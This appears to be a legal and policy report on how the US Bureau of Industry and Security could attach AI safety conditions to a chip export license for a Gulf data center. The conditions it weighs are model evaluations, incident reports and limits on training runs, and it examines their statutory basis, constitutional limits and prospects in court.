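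A company may also be reluctant to report an incident, especially if it thinks BIS will respond by cutting off its chips. The condition should state that a prompt and honest report is not itself evidence of a violation. BIS could also receive reports from other people. The think tank IAPS proposed a voluntary channel for companies' employees and third parties in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment on an earlier BIS proposal for American developers. This suits the Gulf case well, because a user or a victim may notice harmful behavior before the developer does. BIS would not need a license condition to set up the channel, since nobody would have to use it.

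### Confidentiality, paperwork and local law

Section 4820(h) of Title 50 generally protects information that BIS gets through license applications and ECRA reporting requirements from public disclosure, including under the Freedom of Information Act. The Secretary of Commerce can release the information if that is in the national interest, and the responsible congressional committees can request it. The condition should state that BIS collects developers' reports under ECRA so that this protection covers them.

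If incident reports were kept secret, other data centers couldn't use them to prevent similar incidents. BIS could publish short summaries that don't identify the company or explain how to repeat an attack.

The Paperwork Reduction Act is more of an obstacle to evaluations than to incident reports. A reporting duty for one operator would probably stay below the act's threshold of ten persons. But the White House budget office's rules also count any independent companies that the first recipient can be expected to pass the questions on to. So if an operator passed the evaluation duty on to ten tenants, the whole arrangement would probably fall under the act, even if BIS had written to only one company. Clearance normally involves public comment periods of 60 and then 30 days, so BIS should start the process before the first license is ready.

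A US license doesn't override Saudi law. Saudi Arabia restricts transfers of personal data abroad, and records of a user's conversations with a model contain a lot of it. Saudi authorities might also treat the details of an attack on a Saudi power plant as secret. The condition should let developers leave out personal data unless BIS specifically asks for it. While BIS is reviewing the application, the State Department can ask the Saudi government for written assurance that the operator and its tenants may send the reports.

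The condition should include a clause for unforeseen conflicts with local law. If local law prevents a report, the operator would have to tell BIS within the same 72 hours that it is withholding information and name the law. BIS could then pause further shipments until the two governments settle the matter. An operator that can't lawfully promise to do this should not accept the condition.

### The Defense Production Act

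The US government has sought almost the same information before, but under a different law. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do harmful things. The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report them.

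The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct and support domestic industry for the national defense. Section 705 allows the President to get information from "any person" through regulations, subpoenas or other means when necessary or appropriate to administer the act. This expressly includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

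BIS sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule to replace the survey with quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). Each report would cover what the company had done and what it planned for the next six months. A company that stopped meeting the criteria would still have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

The duty would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The Gulf data center would be too small to count as such a cluster, even if it were in the United States, because its 20,000 H100s have a peak speed of about 4 × 10^19 operations per second at the 8-bit precision used in some AI work.

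BIS proposed collecting the results of any red-team tests that companies had run on four subjects: helping non-state actors get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. These subjects cover most of the weapons and cyber tests proposed for the Gulf case, and part of the tests for loss of control. But BIS didn't propose making companies run new tests, so its proposal is a closer precedent for the fallback clause than for a full evaluation duty.

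To fit safety into a law about industrial production, BIS argued that military equipment would increasingly depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable, whether an enemy could disable them, and whether it had to prepare industry for adversaries using them. BIS was more direct about safety in its press release, calling the information vital for ensuring that the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

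Bullock et al. reported that Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether the Defense Production Act allowed this, arguing in part that the act is about producing things, not restricting them. Bullock et al. found the public arguments against the order legally dubious, and nobody had sued by July 2024. They also pointed out that BIS had mostly used section 705 to survey particular industries and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

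No court settled the question. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025, and BIS seems never to have finalized the proposed rule. The 2024 survey appears to be the only time BIS used section 705 to make developers report safety information about their models.

Congress must periodically renew most of the act's powers, including section 705, and they may soon expire. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress later extended them from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A temporary spending law then moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The law took effect when the President signed it on September 2 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

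A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. A committee approved it 41–0 in April, but there was no matching Senate bill as of August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Unless Congress acts by December 11, BIS will lose its authority under section 705. ECRA has no expiry date, which makes it a safer basis for duties that must last for years.

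### Emergency powers and cloud customers

The Biden administration used a third law to cover foreign developers that rented computing power from American cloud companies. In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency about a threat from abroad. The rule would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

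The cloud company would have reported on its customer, much as the Gulf operator would report on its tenants. But it would have reported that the customer was training a certain kind of model, without having to test the model or learn how it later behaved.

BIS seems never to have finalized this rule either. Its identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, but its reports on training were based on Executive Order 14110, which he later revoked. A new version would need only an order from the President and a continuing emergency, not a new act of Congress. It would still fit the Gulf data center poorly, because the proposal was written for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers, and a Saudi operator is neither.

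### Whether these choices reveal a gap in ECRA

The government has used the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, rather than export controls, to require safety information. A challenger could argue that the government's own lawyers may have doubted that ECRA allowed it to do so.

A simpler explanation is that most of the developers were in the United States, so BIS had no export license to attach a condition to. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the 2024 proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons". The cloud rule concerned foreign developers, but BIS has long held that remote access to computing power is not an export. In both cases no item was crossing a border, so the government needed another law even if it believed it could attach such conditions to exports.

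BIS's actions in the autumn of 2024 support this explanation. In September it proposed requiring the reports from American developers under the Defense Production Act. Within a month, in October, it used ECRA to create the Data Center VEU for data centers abroad.

The challenger still has a point about content, because BIS used ECRA to ask foreign operators about security but asked only American developers for red-team results. The information power in section 4813(a)(8) isn't limited to license holders, so BIS could have tried to use it for American developers that sell their models abroad. Its lawyers may have doubted that the results were necessary to carry out export controls, or they may have preferred section 705 because it mentions industry studies and BIS had used it for decades. The second explanation seems more likely, since agencies usually choose the power with the longer record,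 but no public evidence rules out the first.

So the choice of other laws is weak evidence against a condition on the Gulf license. It does show that such a condition can't cover developers who don't use licensed chips, however well it is drafted.

The Defense Production Act might be the better tool for an American tenant in Riyadh, if Congress renews it, because BIS could ask the company for its test results directly, without a flow-down clause or a dispute over whether it was regulating the company through its landlord. For a Saudi or French tenant, the rental contract is more practical. BIS may need both the Act and export control law to get results from every large developer in the data center. Only the export license condition would also require developers to run tests they had not already planned.

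## Limiting training runs

The third condition in the Gulf case, a limit of 10^26 FLOP on any training run without BIS's approval, would be the hardest of the three to defend. Evaluations and incident reports only give BIS information, while a limit stops a tenant from using lawfully delivered chips, in a data center BIS approved, for work that is legal almost everywhere. The run might begin two years after delivery, and the tenant might be a French company training a translation model.

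Training is a use of the chips, so BIS could limit it even under the narrow reading of its power to set conditions. Justifying the limit is harder, because BIS normally restricts a use based on who is behind it or what they intend to do. A limit on training runs might instead rest on the size of the run alone. BIS has moved a long way toward regulating use since 2009, but it has never restricted a use solely because of its size.

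### From the cloud opinions to the remote-access rule

BIS's view that renting out computing power is not an export dates from January 2009, when it answered an October 2008 letter about companies that let customers store data or run programs on the companies' computers. As DeButts (2014) summarizes the reply, the provider must not actually export controlled software or technology. In a later opinion, BIS took the same view of online stores whose customers use software on the seller's servers without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security 2014).

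These opinions don't address what BIS may write into a license for the chips that make the rental possible, so they don't rule out a training limit. Under them, BIS has to work through the chip license, though a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would change that. A challenger could still argue that BIS shouldn't use the chip license to regulate a service it has called outside its rules. BIS's answer is that, whatever business the operator runs with the chips, it holds a controlled item on terms it accepted.

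The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the size of a training run a criterion for export controls under the EAR. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that the most advanced models need large clusters of chips and that training produces weights that are valuable and easy to copy, so it decided to control both the chips and the weights. A new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. Exporters needed a license to send such weights to any country, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. The rule also covered some weights that developers trained abroad on American chips.

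Even this rule did not limit training itself. A developer that passed 10^26 operations needed permission only to move the resulting weights. BIS used the threshold to identify a sensitive product, much as it uses TPP to identify a sensitive chip. The November 2026 rule removed this control, entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. A drafter can therefore no longer cite an export rule in force for the 10^26 threshold.

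BIS's factual findings from 2025 are still somewhat useful. BIS cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also found that exporting the means to produce advanced models raises the risk of theft at any destination, even with a vetted buyer in an allied country with strong export controls. A court would ask why the government abandoned the rule if it still believed these findings. The government could answer that it objected to a worldwide license requirement, not to the facts.

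On May 13, 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement about training. It warned that an exporter may need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if the exporter knows both that the provider will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered providers that already had the chips and later began such training, and Americans who supported it.

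The statement created no new restrictions and only explained how BIS interpreted its existing controls on weapons and military intelligence. BIS did not withdraw the cloud opinions, but it now treated training a model as a use of the chips that could require a license. This approach was weak because it depended on knowledge of the finished model's purpose. A cloud provider rarely knows what a customer's model will eventually do, and a Chinese laboratory that planned to sell its model to the army would be unlikely to disclose that.

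### How section 744.24 works

In November 2026, BIS almost entirely stopped considering purpose. The license requirement in 15 CFR 744.24 depends on whether the exporter knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use the chips to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from a D:5 country or Macau. If a data center's main customer is a Singapore company of unclear ownership, a supplier could not safely ship 5,000 chips to the data center without asking who owns that company.

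A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. If a German data center rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, that is about 11.1 million TPP, so its suppliers need no license under this rule. Renting the same company another 100 at a site in Italy would bring the total above the threshold if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

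It is less clear how to count computing power when a data center has several customers. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". The operator of a data center with two unrelated Chinese customers using 500 H100s each would need to check the regulation's wording before assuming it is under the threshold.

The most important part of the rule for limiting training is that it still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center buys chips for European customers and later gives a Chinese company more than the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license, even if it had no role in the original export. BIS can require this because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to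 Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the cloud opinions considerably but doesn't entirely overturn them.

A training limit could rely on the same reasoning if the license includes the limit in its description of the approved use, so that a run above 10^26 FLOP is a change in end use. If the license says only "commercial cloud computing", a tenant's run above that threshold does not seem to change the end use, because the data center is still renting out computing power.

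Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies when the rule appeared must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, or "face future export restrictions". This is stricter than guidance dated May 31, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using the chips they had. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

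BIS warned of trouble with future shipments instead of declaring that a data center would break the law on the 91st day, perhaps because it doubted that continuing an old service counts as a new transfer. A training limit on chips that the Gulf operator already owned would raise the same doubt, so BIS would probably have to enforce it by withholding the next order.

The license requirement in Section 744.24 depends very little on what customers compute. A Chinese company above the threshold triggers it whether the company is training a language model or modeling the weather. The one exception is for commercial recommender systems. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), it applies only if the customer uses the computing power exclusively for such systems, subject to reporting. A French company could train a model of any size in the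 German data center without anyone needing a license under this section.

The biggest problem for a training limit in the Gulf is that BIS, in the same rule, tied this much computing power to weapons and cyberattacks but chose to restrict it only for companies from certain countries. A challenger would ask why a French tenant's large run is harmless in Germany but dangerous in Riyadh. BIS would need a reason specific to Riyadh, such as a higher risk of theft or diversion.

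A training limit is much easier to justify in a license that section 744.24 requires. If a Chinese company wants to rent 5,000 H100s in Germany, BIS can refuse, and it has said it wants to undermine such companies' ability to train advanced models. It could instead approve the rental for running existing models but forbid large training runs. This would be a security condition rather than a safety one, but it would give BIS practice in writing and checking a limit on training.

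### How much training a threshold allows

TPP measures capacity and FLOP measures work done, so comparing the two thresholds requires a time period. TPP includes the bit length, so dividing the TPP threshold of 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations per second at 16 bits. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so 40 percent of peak speed is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. At that rate, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

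The Gulf operator's 20,000 chips have a peak speed of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 146 days. The run would take 195 days at 30 percent and 117 days at 50 percent. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, so a developer who trained at 8 bits and still achieved 40 percent of the higher peak would finish in 73 days.

The table applies the same 16-bit arithmetic to some well-known models. Meta published the figure for Llama. The DeepSeek figure follows from the model size and amount of training data that the company reported. The others are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI.

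| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s | Time on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3 × 10^24 | 4 months | 5 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 2 years | 1 month |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years | 8 weeks |
| The proposed limit | 10^26 | 10.6 years | 146 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 53 years | 2 years |

A Chinese company that stayed just under the threshold in section 744.24 could still train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size in about four months. But the section would prevent it from training anything close to the largest models, at least in one data center or a linked group of data centers.

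The Gulf limit would not affect the largest models either. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train leading models grows by four to five times a year. If that continued after Grok 4, the biggest runs of late 2026 would be well above 10^27 FLOP. The Gulf data center would need four years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so nobody would train a frontier model there. The limit would instead affect a second group of developers, whose models use about as much computing as the leaders' models did in 2024 or early 2025.

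BIS might still have reason to worry about that group, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance was halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would match one of about 8 × 10^26 two years earlier. A developer can also start from a model someone else has published and skip most of the work.

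The number of operations is a poor permanent measure of danger because a fixed limit gets further from the frontier each year, while the models just below it get more capable. BIS should record why it chose 10^26 operations, ideally with test results showing that models trained with about that many can help with weapons or cyberattacks. It should also commit to reviewing the number every year. Without such evidence, a challenger could fairly argue that BIS picked a round number arbitrarily.

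### Four ways to draft a limit

BIS could limit the number of chips in the data center, the number each tenant may use, or the size of each run, or it could require approval for the largest runs.

| Draft | Fit with the statute | Ease of measurement | Ease of evasion by splitting work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on installed chips | Strong | Easy | Moderate: use a second site |
| Cap per tenant | Fairly strong | Fairly easy | Moderate: use affiliates or a second site |
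| FLOP limit per run | Weak without evidence about size | Hard | Easy, unless the count includes other sites |
| Prior approval above a threshold | Somewhat better than a flat limit | Hard, and in advance | The same, plus low forecasts |

A cap on installed chips is the simplest:

> The operator may not have more than 127 million TPP of licensed chips, about 8,000 H100s, in its data center.

Every export license is for a certain quantity, so capping the number of chips a buyer can receive is little more than a smaller sale, and inspectors can check the cap by counting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also has precedents for such caps. Its January 2026 terms for China included one, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited most countries to 790 million units of total processing performance (about 50,000 H100s) through 2027, outside its special authorizations.

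However, the cap would restrict much more than training. It would cut the operator's order by 60 percent, and the missing 12,000 chips might have run a hospital's software or an airline's chatbot. BIS has to consider the economic cost of its controls, so it would have trouble explaining why it blocked all this work to prevent a few large runs. The cap would also only slow a patient developer down, since 8,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed can reach 10^26 FLOP in about a year. The operator could also put the other 12,000 chips in a country where the export needs no license.

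A cap per tenant leaves the order intact:

> The operator may not give any tenant and its affiliates combined access to more than 63 million TPP of licensed chips (about 4,000 H100s) at one time.

A tenant at this cap would need two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and few developers would wait that long for one model. The operator already assigns chips to tenants and bills them, so it has the records to apply the cap without inspecting anyone's model. The cap's wording is close to section 744.24, which also measures access in TPP. A court would recognize the cap as a limit on access to a controlled item.

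But BIS would have to explain why a control it wrote for companies from D:5 countries and Macau should apply to every tenant. The cap would also restrict a tenant that trains no models but needs 10,000 chips to answer its users' questions. BIS could exempt chips that only run finished models, but operators would then have to find out what their tenants are doing, which removes much of the draft's appeal. A tenant might also evade the cap by renting through two companies that hide their common owner. The duty to investigate ownership under section 744.24 would help, since operators will have to set up such checks anyway.

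A FLOP limit applies to training directly and leaves other work alone:

> No one may use the licensed chips for any part of a training run that its developer expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP in total, counting training on other computers.

The operator can't measure by itself how much computing a tenant uses for training, but it can calculate an upper bound from the tenant's chip-hours. An H100 performs at most about 7 × 10^18 operations in an hour at 8 bits, so reaching 10^26 operations takes at least 14 million chip-hours. BIS could require a declaration only from tenants that pass this number. A tenant with 2,000 chips would take almost ten months to reach it, so most tenants would never have to declare anything. The rest would have to state how much of their use was training, and BIS would largely have to trust them.

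The condition also needs a careful definition of a training run. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then train it further on particular skills, sometimes for months. They may also discard failed attempts. The condition should count every stage that contributes to the final weights, including later training of the same model, and exclude discarded experiments. It should also count the training behind any earlier model whose weights the developer started from. Otherwise, a company could avoid the limit by renaming the model halfway through. A developer that starts from another company's published weights may only be able to estimate how much training went into them.

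The most serious weakness is that a tenant could split a training run between sites. It could train a model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP in Riyadh, which would take about 132 days on the whole data center, then copy the weights to Frankfurt and finish there. If BIS counted only the licensed chips, the tenant would have complied. A rule on linked data centers wouldn't solve this, because the two sites never have to work together. It is better suited to runs split across sites simultaneously, which is practical for companies with fast connections between sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023.

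Counting all the training closes most of this gap, but it brings BIS closer to regulating the developer's activities instead of the use of an exported item. The wording above is meant to regulate only that use. It counts the Frankfurt training but forbids only the use of the Riyadh chips, so a developer that stops using them is free of the duty. The tenant in the example would break the condition if it had planned the Frankfurt stage from the start, but not if it decided on that stage later, and BIS would find it hard to prove which had happened.

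Prior approval uses the same count but allows the larger runs that BIS accepts:

> A developer must get BIS's approval before using the licensed chips for a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP, counting any training on other computers.

Requiring buyers to ask permission for larger training runs is milder than a flat ban, which helps BIS show that it is restricting only what is necessary. BIS could also present the requirement as ordinary licensing, in which it approves the chips for cloud computing and smaller runs, and anyone who wants to use them for something else has to ask. A data center has to ask in the same way under section 744.24 when it takes on a large Chinese customer.

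However, the approval requirement resembles the preclearance that Executive Order 14409 did not authorize. BIS would have to base its decisions on the developer's plans, because a model can't be tested before it is trained. Without published criteria, BIS could delay a Saudi company's model for months to protect an American competitor. Developers would also be tempted to understate their forecasts, giving a figure just below the limit, such as 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and later saying they needed more. The condition should therefore require a new request as soon as the forecast changes, before the run passes the limit.

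Security gives BIS a better basis for the decision. In 2025 it found that the risk of theft may be most acute for the largest and most advanced models, and it can assess a building's locks, staff and networks before any training begins. A drafter who wants some control over large runs could use this version:

> A developer must notify BIS at least 30 days before using the licensed chips for a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP in total, counting training on other computers. The run may begin unless BIS finds within that period that the data center cannot adequately protect the model's weights from theft.

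BIS could defend this clause on the military grounds in section 4811, and it could answer the objection about the French tenant in Riyadh if the data center there were less secure than the one in Germany. The 30-day limit keeps BIS from blocking a run by doing nothing. A challenger could still call the clause preclearance, since BIS can refuse a run. The clause would not address a dangerous model in a secure data center, so BIS would have to combine it with the tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

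## Legal limits and court challenges

A license condition can be illegal even if it serves a lawful aim and falls within BIS's licensing power, because some laws forbid certain terms whatever their purpose. For chip exports, these limits are ECRA's ban on license fees, the Constitution's ban on export taxes, an exemption for informational materials and the First Amendment's protection of speech. Congress also blocked the usual way of suing over export controls, so there may be no way to get a court to strike down an unlawful condition.

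### The 25 percent payment for chips sold to China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received 25 percent of a sum he did not specify. The government couldn't charge Nvidia for the license itself, because section 4815(c) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code prohibits any fee "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a license application. The ban also covers applications for any "other authorization", such as Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) status.

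The administration collected the money as an import tariff instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. BIS's January 2026 rule requires testing in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country before they go to China. The day before BIS published that rule, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on such chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centers, startups, research, repairs and most other domestic uses, so the tariff may fall only on chips bound for other countries.

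Opponents can argue that the tariff is in effect a license fee, since it appeared alongside the new license policy and the two seem designed to work together. Defenders can reply that the tariff might also fall on some chips for domestic use, and that an exporter could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban on such fees and did not predict who would win.

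The defenders can also point to the statute's wording, which bans fees connected with submitting, processing or considering a license application. An importer pays the tariff when the chips arrive, not when it applies. On this reading, BIS can't charge for handling the application, but the government can take a share of the sale. The opponents' reading still seems slightly better, because "in connection with" is a broad phrase and the payment was the announced price of a more favorable review.

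In the Gulf case, BIS should not make approval depend on a payment, such as a contribution to an American fund for AI safety research. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not include a power to tax them. By the same reasoning, a power to impose "conditions" on exports probably doesn't include a power to raise money from them.

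### Whether paying an evaluator counts as a fee

A tenant that had to hire a private laboratory to test its model would also be paying because of a license condition, but the government would not be charging or receiving the money. If every compliance cost were a fee, BIS couldn't require locks or guards at a data center either. The January 2026 rule already requires exporters to use an independent laboratory, and the Congressional Research Service discussed the fee ban in connection with the tariff, not the testing.

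If BIS refused to review an application until the operator had bought a report from one named company, the cost of that report would be much closer to a charge for considering the application. It would be closer still if the company passed part of its income to the government. BIS should therefore let tenants choose among qualified evaluators and require testing only after it approves the application.

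Even if this isn't a fee, a challenger might question whether BIS has the power to make companies pay for their own monitoring. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 Supreme Court case on deference to agencies, began with a similar dispute. A federal fisheries agency had made herring boats pay for the observers they carried, at up to $710 a day by its own estimate. Congress had clearly allowed the agency to require observers but had not clearly said who would pay for them in that fishery. The Court changed the rules on deference and sent the case back without deciding whether the agency could make the boats pay. BIS would rely on its power to require "measures for compliance", but that power helps only if the tests support a valid limit on how tenants may use the chips.

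### The Constitution's ban on export taxes

The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids taxes and duties on goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has also applied it to some taxes that aren't on the goods themselves. It struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany a shipment, because every export needs one. It also twice struck down taxes on marine insurance for exports. But it allowed a general income tax on a company whose business was mostly exporting, because the tax applied equally to everyone's income.

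The 25 percent payment is hard to place between these cases. The government collects it on imports, which the clause doesn't cover. But the chips would probably never enter the United States if BIS didn't require tests there, so one could call the tariff a tax on goods already on their way abroad. The government may charge exporters a "user fee" for a service it provides, if the charge roughly matches their use of the service. A percentage of a chip's value does not look like such a fee, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration doesn't appear to have defended the payment as one.

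A requirement to test AI models is not a tax under the Constitution's Export Clause, because it raises no revenue. The clause may not apply to most Gulf shipments anyway. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Riyadh needs a US license under the foreign direct product rule, but it is not exported "from any State", as the clause requires. If BIS sent Gulf-bound chips through an American laboratory, as it does under its China policy, the clause would cover them, and any payment BIS required would face a constitutional objection.

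The Export Clause's ban on taxing exports has an exception for user fees, but the fee ban in section 4815(c) does not. If the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested tenants' models and charged them what the tests cost, the charge could pass as a user fee under the Export Clause but could still violate section 4815(c). Government testing should therefore be free unless BIS can keep the charge clearly separate from the application. Congress could repeal the fee ban, but it can't authorize a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

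### Informational materials

In section 4813(b) of the U.S. Code, Congress barred BIS from using ECRA to control the export of anything that IEEPA exempts from the President's emergency powers. IEEPA exempts "information or informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks. In 2020, federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

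An H100 is not informational material, so section 4813(b) doesn't stop BIS from licensing chips or limiting how a data center uses them. A research paper that a tenant produces in the data center is plainly exempt in most cases. A court could rule either way on the tenant's model weights, which are information in the ordinary sense but also work like a machine. The exemption also has an exception for information that the export statute before ECRA controlled for reasons such as national security and nonproliferation. Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018, and a court would have to decide how much of the exception still applies.

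Bullock et al. note that the EAR generally doesn't cover software that its developer has published without restrictions, so BIS usually can't restrict the release of open-source software. If BIS used a chip license to forbid tenants in Riyadh to publish their model weights, it would be trying to impose indirectly a restriction it normally can't impose directly. BIS could argue that it was limiting the use of a chip, not the export of information. That argument is weaker for a ban on publication than for a limit on training, because publishing a finished model doesn't require the chips.

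### Speech and the encryption cases

The First Amendment has limited export controls before. In the 1990s, the US government required a license to export encryption software, and it treated posting a program online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that his source code was protected expression and that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak.

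The precedent is weaker than it sounds because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left the trial court to decide whether the rules were valid. Another trial court had upheld similar controls in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) because the government was concerned with what the software did, not the ideas it expressed.

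BIS could argue that model weights are less like speech than Bernstein's program was, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads billions of weights. A challenger could reply that developers share weights so that other researchers can study and build on them. The Supreme Court seems never to have settled the point.

The judges in *Bernstein* objected that officials had broad discretion and that applicants couldn't get a court to review a refusal. Both objections would apply if an American tenant needed BIS's permission to publish a model. They have less force against a requirement to test the model and submit the results, since the developer could publish without waiting for an answer. The 30-day notice proposed for large training runs falls in between, because BIS could block a run, but only over the risk of theft.

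### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, and an American tenant could object to the reports on that ground. Courts tend to let the government require people to disclose plain facts in commercial settings. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" explain that clients might still owe costs. Courts are more suspicious when a company must take a position on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

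A summary of test methods and results is closer to plain fact. BIS should not ask a developer to certify that its model is "safe" or "aligned with human values", because those are opinions that researchers dispute. Keeping the reports confidential would also help against a First Amendment challenge. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's First Amendment objection to filing a list of its holdings, partly because the manager had to disclose the list only to the agency.

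BIS would probably add that nobody forced the tenant to rent these chips, but that argument has limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS abroad. A tenant could cite that decision against a requirement to endorse a view about AI, but the decision would be much less useful against a request for test results.

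Foreign companies are in a weaker position. The same AIDS program returned to the Supreme Court in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), where the Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights and cannot rely on the rights of their American affiliates. A Saudi operator therefore has no speech claim against a condition on its data center, and neither does a French tenant in Riyadh. If an American developer rented through a separate Saudi subsidiary, the subsidiary would have no claim either, but the American parent could still object if BIS required it to write the reports.

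### The lawsuits that section 4821 leaves

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. In section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code (*Administrative procedure*), Congress exempted nearly everything BIS does under ECRA from that kind of review. The two exceptions deal with penalty proceedings. An exporter thus can't bring an ordinary APA suit arguing that BIS ignored evidence or chose 10^26 FLOP arbitrarily, which would otherwise be among the strongest objections to a poorly explained condition.

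A company can still challenge a safety condition in three ways. It can bring a constitutional claim, because courts don't assume that Congress meant to bar such claims. It can ask for ultra vires review, which covers plain violations of the statute. Or it can wait until the government tries to punish it for breaking the condition and argue in its defense that the condition was never lawful. An administrative law judge at the Commerce Department may be reluctant to accept that argument, but a federal court hearing a prosecution would interpret the statute for itself.

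### Ultra vires review

In *Changji Esquel*, Katsas set out a three-part test. The law that blocks ordinary review must do so by implication rather than expressly, the challenger must have no other way to get its claim reviewed, and the agency must plainly have violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in its statute. The first part does not appear to rule out every case under ECRA. Section 4821 is express, but it excludes only review under the APA, and the court went on to decide the case on the third part.

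That third part is very hard to satisfy, as the D.C. Circuit had explained two weeks before *Changji Esquel* in a case FedEx brought against the Commerce Department. An ordinary mistake in reading the statute isn't enough, and judges give the government extra deference when the statute concerns foreign policy or national security. Katsas also doubted that this kind of review covers an agency's breach of its own rules. If BIS skipped a step in Part 750 before adding a safety condition, the Gulf exporter might have no remedy.

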